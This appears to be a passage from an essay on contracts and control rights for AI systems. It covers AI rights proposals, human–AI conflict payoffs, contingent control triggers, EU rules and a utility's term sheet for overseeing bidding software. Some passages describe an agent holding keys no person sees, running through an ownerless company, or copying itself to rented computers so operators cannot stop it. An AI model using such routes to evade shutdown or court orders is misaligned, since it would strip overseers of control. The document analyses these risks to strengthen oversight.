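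Contracts create value for humans and AI systems to share. A court could not enforce a peace treaty between them, because the winner of a war would control the court, but it could enforce a small trade, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more to each side than the 5,000 it would get from attacking. AI systems would also need property rights to keep what they earn, and the right to sue anyone who damages them. Companies already have all these rights without being human. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* claims that property and contract rights for AGIs would lay the groundwork for better economic outcomes.

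The arithmetic requires a long series of trades in which each counts for almost as much as the one before. Salib and Goldstein set aside the fact that people value later gains less, because they say this would generally just require more trades. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the payoff from attacking. For trading to be worth more, the reduction has to be below 0.06% per trade. Two sides that trade many times a day could meet this condition, but the same calculation applies to any risk that trade will stop, for instance because people run out of things to offer.

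Their model also assumes that a side that attacks ends up with 5,000, however much it earned from trade before. If it could keep those earnings, only the prospect of future trade would give it a reason not to attack. Peace would then be least secure when AI systems expected to need people less. Even in the original model, trade does not guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking first.

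Salib and Goldstein recognize that rights could make AI systems more dangerous by letting them accumulate wealth. They would make the rights conditional on duties, such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight, not buying weapons or political influence, and reporting how they use computing power. They would also deny AI systems any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep comprehensive secrets. Their proposal relies heavily on these limits to keep people safe, and someone would have to be able to enforce them against a very capable system.

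### Entrenchment, responsibility and investment

Rights granted to AI systems may be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein discuss the worry that granting them early would be irreversible, and reply that people would unite to withdraw the rights after a frightening event, such as a failed attempt to seize power. That seems plausible for a sudden attack, but it doesn't address the slower loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which no single event would alarm anyone. By the time people wanted to withdraw the rights, AI systems might own assets that hospitals and pension funds depended on.

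Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late, partly because making a sacrifice to grant them early would show that people intend to cooperate. But if the grant is hard to reverse, waiting for better evidence about AI systems' aims is also valuable. A few narrow contracts that a court or regulator could cancel would provide some of that evidence at less risk.

Giving AI systems rights could also dilute human responsibility. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that machines are tools, not persons. He warned that giving them rights or legal personality risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who are harmed to face a faceless entity.

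His worry has an economic version. Suppose a $1 million precaution would cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 4%. The precaution reduces the expected harm by $3 million, so a company that would have to pay for the accident takes it. An AI system that is a legal person with only $2 million in assets can lose no more than that. The precaution reduces its expected loss by only $120,000, so it has no financial reason to spend the $1 million. A company could exploit this by moving its riskiest work into such a system.

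Hadfield and Koh note that legal personhood for agents would require them to hold assets that a court could seize. The law could set a minimum level of assets or require insurance. Alternatively, every agent could be registered to a person or company that is liable for whatever it does. Hadfield and Koh see a problem here too, because the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users are giving agents increasingly general instructions. Registration is still the better starting point for present systems, because the person or company deploying an agent can usually buy insurance or decide not to deploy it.

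Property-rights theory gives little support to letting AI systems own assets. In Hart and Moore's model, ownership is useful mainly because it gives the owner a reason to invest more. But an AI system's effort depends on its training and on the computing power people give it, and Hadfield and Koh point out that designers can in principle build agents that don't shirk. If the system would work equally hard without owning anything, making it an owner only weakens everyone else's incentives.

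In the battery example, suppose an AI system owned the battery, and the system, the utility and the provider all had to agree before any of them earned anything. With an equal three-way split, the utility would keep about 3.3 of each 10 that its work produces, and the provider 2 of each 6. They would invest 3.3 and 2, and the net value would be about 37.8, compared with 51 when the utility and the provider each held a veto and 61.5 when the utility owned the battery. A developer would also have less reason to build a system whose earnings it could not keep.

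The theory would favour AI ownership if a system had aims of its own and worked better for its own gain, or if it were indispensable. In the second case, making the system replaceable may be the better remedy, as it was with the provider. Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights doesn't depend on investment. They want rights to prevent a conflict, so we should judge their proposal by whether it would make people safer.

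### Keys and companies without owners

An AI system can control money without any new rights. Whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and the network doesn't check whether the spender is a person. If the deployer keeps a copy of the key, the deployer can move the money at any time, and the AI system is only handling the deployer's funds.

Software can instead create the key inside a secure computing environment, such as those proposed for selling inventions, so that no person ever sees it. The agent can then exclude everyone else from the money, as an owner could, but without legal title. Whoever runs the computer can still switch it off, but the money may then be lost to everyone, so each side can block the other. An agent that could also rent computers and copy itself to them would be even harder to stop, because its operator could no longer stop it by cutting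 the power.

An AI system that cannot hold title itself might still control property through a limited liability company, a type of business whose founders write many of its rules themselves. The law professor Shawn Bayern has described how a person could set up such a company, write into its operating agreement that it will do whatever a particular program decides, and then resign as its only member. If the company survives the resignation, it can own property, sign contracts and sue. It would have no human owner, and the AI system would direct it without becoming a legal person itself.

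Whether the company survives is uncertain. Bayern's argument rests on the wording of American company statutes, and other legal scholars dispute it. A model law that many US states have drawn on dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override, but a court might disagree. A legislature could also settle the matter by requiring every company to have a human or a conventional firm behind it.

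Combining a memberless company with a wallet that only the company's program can open would be worse than using either alone. A court can normally order a company's managers to pay its debts, and punish them if they refuse. With this combination, the court could rule against the company, but nobody could carry out the order. A deployer that wants an agent to pay its own bills can avoid this by keeping the account in the deployer's name, holding a second key and limiting the agent's daily spending.

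## Writing control rights that can be used

A second key or a spending limit is only useful if somebody knows when to use it. Suppose the utility's contract lets it take over the battery "if performance is unsatisfactory". The supplier could dispute what counts as unsatisfactory while its software kept bidding. The parties can avoid this with contingent control, in which the right to decide passes to another party when a stated, checkable event occurs. They have to agree on the event, who confirms it, and how the new holder will run the battery.

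### Why control should move in bad times

In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton worked out when contingent control is better than leaving one party in charge permanently. In their model, an investor pays for a project run by an entrepreneur who has no money. The investor wants only money, while the entrepreneur also gets private benefits, such as satisfaction or a better reputation, which she cannot transfer to the investor.

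In *Financial Contracting*, Hart illustrates the conflict with a decision about whether to close a project early. The entrepreneur receives 10% of the money and gets private benefits worth $100 if the project continues. If closing would save $200, it is the better choice, but an entrepreneur with control would continue because she would gain only $20 from closing and lose the $100. If closing would save only $80, continuing is better, but an investor with control would close the project to collect his $72.

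Bargaining can correct only one of these mistakes. If the entrepreneur has control when closing would save $200, the investor can pay her between $80 and $180 to close, and both will gain. If the investor has control when closing would save $80, she would have to pay him between $72 and $92 to continue, but she can't because she has no money, which is why she needed an investor.

This seems to favour leaving her in control, but the investor would then have to pay for every sensible closure and might not earn enough to justify funding the project. The table extends Hart's example by assuming that the two situations are equally likely and that the parties split any gain from bargaining evenly. It compares each arrangement with a project that never closes early.

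| Who decides whether to close | Average total gain | Investor's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur | $50 | $25 |
| Investor if closing would save $200, otherwise entrepreneur | $50 | $90 |
| Investor | $40 | $126 |

An investor who can break even with $25 or less from this decision can leave it to the entrepreneur. One who needs between $25 and $90 will insist on contingent control, which still always leads to the right choice. One who needs more than $90 must have control throughout, but will then sometimes close a project that should continue.

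Investor control usually suits bad times, because the cost of carrying on rises when a business does badly, while the private benefits may stay much the same. Hart points out that it can instead suit good times, since a successful company may outgrow its founder. But a founder who expected to lose control by succeeding would have less reason to work hard, and might waste money to make a good year look bad. If the utility could take over its supplier's software once the battery had earned a certain amount, the supplier would have a similar reason to keep earnings just below that amount.

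The supplier resembles the entrepreneur in other ways. It gains data and a reference for future customers by running the battery, so it may want to keep its system on even when switching it off would be better. A small supplier may be unable to compensate the utility for leaving it on, while a large one has the money but no time to negotiate in a five-minute market. Contingent control is useful in both cases, though Aghion and Bolton modelled only the lack of money.

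Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that in an earlier version of his model with Aghion, the two sides disagreed because the entrepreneur was more optimistic than the investor. Other economists persuaded Bolton and Aghion to use private benefits instead. The earlier version may fit AI suppliers better, since a supplier may sincerely believe that its system is right to buy at the price cap. A trigger should therefore not depend on anyone's forecast. Bolton also considers the model too abstract for practical use, and a published comment on the model, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that the main result needs an additional condition.

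### What venture capitalists write into contracts

Venture capitalists, who fund young companies, face much the same problem as the investor in the model. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) analysed the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999.

Almost 73% of the deals made some right or payment depend on a later event. The most common condition, in 41% of deals, was that the founder stayed with the company. About 17% had conditions on financial results, 9% on other results, such as a patent or a drug approval, and 11% on actions, such as hiring an executive. Voting control could change hands in 18% of all deals and 25% of companies' first venture capital deals.

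Many of the triggers were simple. In one deal, the investors gained voting control if earnings before interest and taxes fell below an agreed amount. In others, they gained three more board seats if the company's net worth fell too low, or a majority of the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Hart notes that control in such deals can shift without a missed payment, unlike in an ordinary loan, perhaps because start-ups often earn little at first.

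Control could also return to the founders. In 95% of deals, the investors had to give up most of their special rights if the company sold shares to the public at a high enough price, typically three times what they had paid. A utility could similarly relax its limits on an AI system after a year without serious errors.

Investors also took more control when they knew less. They were almost 30% more likely to have voting control in companies with no revenue yet. Kaplan and Strömberg's follow-up study of 67 investments, *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions* (2002), found that investors had more control when risk was greater. An AI system that is new to a site resembles a company without revenue, so its deployer has good reason to start with tight limits.

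These contracts support Aghion and Bolton's idea that people allocate control separately from financial returns and make it depend on events. They don't show that contingent control improves results, which the study did not try to measure. Kaplan and Strömberg also already had relationships with the 14 firms, which were probably better than average.

### Choosing triggers and checking them

A good trigger is easy to confirm, hard to fake, and hard for the party that gains from it to cause. If an outage gives the utility free use of the supplier's code, the utility might cut the data feed itself to cause one. One protection is to give the new holder only the powers it needs to run the battery, and no right to use the code elsewhere.

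| Trigger | Who confirms it | How a party could game it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid bids for 30 minutes | Market operator's records | Supplier restarts the software every 29 minutes; utility cuts the data feed | Also count total downtime per day; exclude faults in the utility's own systems |
| 9 or more errors in 200 sampled decisions | Independent engineer, who draws the sample | Supplier's system avoids hard decisions; utility calls every loss an error | Define errors in advance; sample difficult evenings separately |
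| Supplier's insolvency | Court or public register | Supplier delays filing while its engineers leave | Add earlier signs, such as an unpaid cloud bill |
| Failed audit | Auditor whom neither side chooses alone | Supplier tidies up before the visit; utility presses for a harsh finding | Surprise visits; a quick second opinion |

The definition of an error must not depend on hindsight. A bid that lost money may have been sensible when the system made it, but a bid that broke an agreed limit or relied on stale data was an error even if it made money. If a certification standard for AI agents exists, the parties can borrow its tests for audits.

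The parties also have to decide how sensitive a trigger should be. Suppose a properly working system makes errors in 2% of its decisions, and the utility can take over if a monthly sample of 200 decisions contains at least 9 errors. The system would reach that threshold in about 2% of months, so there would be a 22% chance of at least one false alarm a year. If the error rate tripled to 6%, the test would catch the change in the first month about 85% of the time.

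Requiring two bad months in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm to under 0.5% a year. But it would catch the tripled error rate within two months only 73% of the time, and the faulty system would keep control for at least a month longer. As a compromise, a first bad month could halve the amount of power the system may trade, and a second could move control to the utility.

Sometimes no measure is good enough to base a contract on. Kaplan and Strömberg found that contracts in volatile, research-intensive industries relied less on performance targets and more on rewards for founders who stayed, which in practice left the judgement to the board. They suggest that targets in such industries are noisier and easier to game. A utility that cannot define errors well might do better with a one-year contract that it can decline to renew.

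Once a trigger has occurred, the supplier may offer the utility a discount to ignore it. As with an option that excludes renegotiation, the trigger protects people's investments only if both sides expect it to take effect. The parties can make enforcement more credible by having the auditor or escrow agent act on the trigger without a request from either of them.

### The cost of using a right

Hart describes shareholders who can force a manager to pay out spare cash, but only by spending time and money on a fight. The manager therefore pays out just enough that a fight isn't worthwhile. By the same reasoning, if taking over the battery would cost the utility $50,000 in overtime and lost trading, the supplier can let poor service cost the utility almost that much before the utility reacts. If practicing the takeover cuts that cost to $5,000, the supplier has to keep to a higher standard,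 even if the utility never takes over.

Who holds the right also matters. In Hart's example, a creditor intervenes sooner than a shareholder with the same costs of intervening, because a creditor who accepts less than he is owed may never recover the rest. The right to stop the battery should likewise go to someone with a lot to lose by waiting. An operator who is responsible for safety is a better choice than a trader whose bonus depends on the evening's revenue.

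### Instruments and how they fail

A reserved power is a decision that only a named person may make, such as whether to approve an update. It prevents whoever happens to be operating the system from making that decision by default. It causes delay, and it fails if the named person is asleep, has left the company or approves everything. The contract should name a deputy and specify whether silence counts as approval or refusal. For updates, it should count as refusal.

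Separate custody of keys prevents one person from misusing the asset alone. Suppose three people each hold a key, and each has a 90% chance of responding within five minutes at night. If two particular people must both act, they will both respond in time 81% of the time. If any two of the three are enough, the figure rises to 97%. The protection against misuse fails if one administrator can reset all three keys. Stopping the software should need only one person, because a delay could do harm, but restarting it or moving money should need two.

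In an escrow arrangement, a neutral company keeps a copy of the supplier's code and model weights and releases it after an agreed event. This protects the utility if the supplier disappears. The escrow company charges a fee, someone has to update the deposit after every new version, and thieves might steal the extra copy. Escrowed weights are useless without computers that can run them and staff who know how. The deposit may also lack the supplier's test cases or its instructions for building the software. If the supplier rents its main model from a larger provider, it doesn't have those weights to deposit, so escrow covers only the parts it made itself.

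Step-in rights let the utility temporarily run the service using the supplier's systems and staff, then hand it back, so the service can continue without a change of software. Suppliers charge for the risk and will want limits on what the utility can see. Step-in rights fail if the staff have already left, or if the supplier runs many customers on shared computers and cannot safely give one of them access. The parties should fix the price of the supplier's help in advance, or the supplier can use an emergency to demand more money.

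A notice period has to be at least as long as the work it is meant to allow. If fitting a substitute takes 60 days and the supplier has to give only 30 days' notice, a battery that earns $8,000 a day would lose $240,000 in the gap. But long notice periods can tie the utility to a supplier it wants to leave. Notice periods also give little protection against a government order that takes effect the same day, or against a supplier that has run out of money.

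A second supplier protects against all of these. In the earlier example of an AI system that refuses to work, a tested substitute cut the cost of replacing the system from $600,000 to $20,000. If the utility has a 5% chance of needing to switch in any year, the substitute is worth $29,000 a year, before counting its effect on bargaining. This protection fails if both suppliers depend on the same model or cloud company.

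A manual mode preserves the fallback that was worth 8.1 in the worked example. It can mean anything from leaving the battery idle at a safe charge to bidding by hand, and the contract should specify which. Maintaining it mainly takes staff time for practice. The mode fails when people lose the skill, and people bidding by hand will rarely match software that bids every five minutes. Even an operator who can only put the battery into a safe state gives the traders time to arrive.

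### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted in 2022, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its rules on outside technology suppliers are a useful model even for an ordinary utility, which the Act doesn't cover. Article 28 requires firms to have exit plans that are documented, sufficiently tested and periodically reviewed. Firms must also identify alternatives and be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business or harming their clients.

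Article 30, as published on EUR-Lex, requires every contract for such services to provide for the return of the firm's data in an easily accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent or the contract ends. The supplier must help with incidents at no extra cost or at a price fixed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and require the supplier to report anything that might seriously affect the service. During a mandatory transition period, the supplier must keep providing the service while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house.

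These terms leave some gaps for AI. The required list includes the firm's data but not a model the supplier has fitted to those data, so a customer that wants the model has to negotiate for it. A transition period also can't make a bankrupt supplier keep its staff or let a provider ignore a government order. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a warning from Copla, a compliance company, that a firm may have the right to end a contract but be unable to leave in practice.

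On 31 July 2026, Europe's three financial supervisory authorities issued a statement on the risks of the most advanced AI models. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) explains that the statement creates no new legal duties for AI providers, but that providers should expect more questions from banks about how their models fail, which subcontractors they rely on and how they would keep the service running. The authorities also ask firms to keep complete inventories of their technology, including AI components. A utility would need a similar inventory before deciding which rights to negotiate.

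The EU AI Act addresses a different problem, whether people can control a system while it is running. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

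These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. National Law Review confirms that the December 2027 date applies to critical infrastructure. Systems of a type already on the market before the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

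Even then, the duties may not cover a battery's bidding software. For electricity supply, the Act's list covers AI systems that serve as safety components. Under the new definition, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's preamble, a system meant only to improve performance or automate a task has no safety function. Software used only to get the best price would probably fall outside the list, unless its failure could endanger people or property. Software that also keeps the battery from overheating would probably fall inside. A utility should want a working stop control in both cases.

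### Testing a right

In a timed takeover exercise, the utility triggers an alarm without warning the operator and measures how long each step takes. It should tell the market operator beforehand and have someone ready to end the exercise. Suppose the alarm sounds after 30 seconds, the operator reaches the screen 60 seconds later, decides in 90 seconds and stops the software in another 30. In those 210 seconds, a 20-megawatt battery charging at full power at the AU$20,300 cap would buy about AU$24,000 worth of electricity. Market rules may also require the battery to follow the instruction for the current five minutes.

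The utility has to use its right in advance to prevent that purchase, because the operator would not be fast enough even with more practice. It could, for instance, install a filter that blocks any bid to buy above a set price. The filter should run on a computer that the supplier cannot change. The exercise is still useful because it shows whether the operator can stop the second and third purchases.

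To test the escrow arrangement, the utility can give the deposit to engineers who do not work for the supplier. They build the software on computers the utility controls, feed it last month's market data, and compare its bids with those in the logs. They should list everything they had to ask the supplier for, because the supplier may not be available next time. If the test takes three weeks, the utility needs another way to run the battery for that long.

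A utility can begin a trial switch of provider by having the second supplier's system produce bids without submitting them to the market. If the bids look sound, the system can run the battery for a day, then for a week that includes high prices. The utility should record the lost earnings and how long the first supplier took to hand over the data. The trial should end with a switch back to the first supplier, since being unable to reverse the change is itself a risk.

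Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) summarises an EU technical standard that calls for a separate exit plan for each contract, tested against realistic scenarios that include long and unexpected interruptions. For a utility, one such scenario might be a supplier that can't be reached on the first day of a heatwave.

One successful takeover exercise is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Even after 12 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Because full exercises are expensive, the utility should run weekly tests of the parts that fail most easily, such as logins, alarms and phone numbers.

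### Signs that control has lapsed

A reviewer who never refuses an update may not be checking carefully. If one update in 20 deserved refusal, a careful reviewer would approve 60 in a row only about 5% of the time. But the updates may have improved, so the utility should run the earlier test with deliberate faults before blaming the reviewer. It should also worry if nobody on its staff can explain a recent change, if the first response to every alarm is to call the supplier, or if nobody has tested a fallback for a year.

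Another sign is that a trigger occurs and nobody acts on it. The utility may have good reasons to overlook one outage. But if it overlooks five, the supplier will expect it to overlook the sixth, and in some legal systems the supplier could argue that the utility has given up the right. The utility should record each decision not to act, with a reason and an expiry date.

These signs are more useful if they have automatic consequences. For example, if a takeover exercise is more than a year overdue, the AI system's power limit could fall by half until the utility completes one. The traders would then lose money by postponing the exercise, so they would have their own reason to insist on it.

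### A term sheet for a mid-sized utility

The utility in this example owns a 20-megawatt battery and has an operator on duty at all times and two traders who work during the day. Its supplier fits AI software to the site but rents part of the underlying model from a larger provider. The utility keeps the residual control right because it made the investments that would be hardest to replace. A control map like the earlier one would show whether each person named here can act in time. The limits are starting points to adjust after the first tests.

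| Decision or event | Who decides | Trigger, and who confirms it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine bids | Supplier's AI system, within the utility's limits | None | Every five minutes |
| Limits on price, charge and daily cycles | Head of trading | None; a filter outside the supplier's control enforces them | From the next bid |
| Stopping the software | Operator on duty, alone | Any alarm or serious doubt; no proof needed | 5 minutes |
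| Restarting the software | Operator and a trader together | Trader confirms that the cause is gone | Manual mode until both agree |
| Ordinary update | Engineering manager or deputy | Supplier gives notice; utility's engineers test the update on past evenings | 15 working days; silence means refusal |
| Urgent security update | Supplier, after telling the control room | Independent engineer reviews it afterwards | Immediate; review within 3 days |
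| Outage | Operator on duty; operations director for step-in | No valid bids for 30 minutes, or for 2 hours in one day, by the market operator's records | Manual mode within 30 minutes; step-in after 24 hours, for up to 30 days |
| Too many errors | Head of trading | 9 or more in 200 decisions, counted by the independent engineer | Half power from the next day; second supplier within 14 days of a second bad month in a row |
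| Failed audit | Operations director | Serious fault still present 30 days after the auditor reported it | Affected function off the same day |
| Supplier's insolvency | Escrow agent releases the code; operations director decides how to use it | Court filing, or 14 days without service or reply | Release within 2 working days |
| Withdrawal of the rented model | Operations director | Notice from the provider or a government | Manual mode at once; second supplier within 2 days |
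| Grid emergency | Market operator | Market operator's own order | Immediate |
| New use of the battery | Operations director | Warrantor agrees in writing | 30 days |
| New use of the battery's data | Operations director | Supplier's written request | 30 days; silence means refusal |
| Overdue test | Nobody; the power limit falls automatically | Internal auditor finds no successful test in the past year | Half power from the next day |
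| Exit for any other reason | Operations director | Utility gives 90 days' notice and pays the supplier's unrecovered fitting costs | Supplier continues for up to 6 months at the current price |
| Anything else | Operator on duty, then operations director | None | Immediate; director confirms or reverses within 24 hours |

The supplier also needs protection, or it will invest too little in fitting its software to the site. The utility may use the escrowed code only for this battery, and step-in ends once the supplier shows that its service works again. After three months without a trigger, the supplier can ask for wider trading limits.

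The last row is the residual control right. The operator comes first because the director may be asleep, and the director's review limits how long a mistake can last. The utility should promise in writing not to punish an operator who stops the software in good faith. Otherwise, the operator may wait for the director's permission while the AI system keeps deciding.
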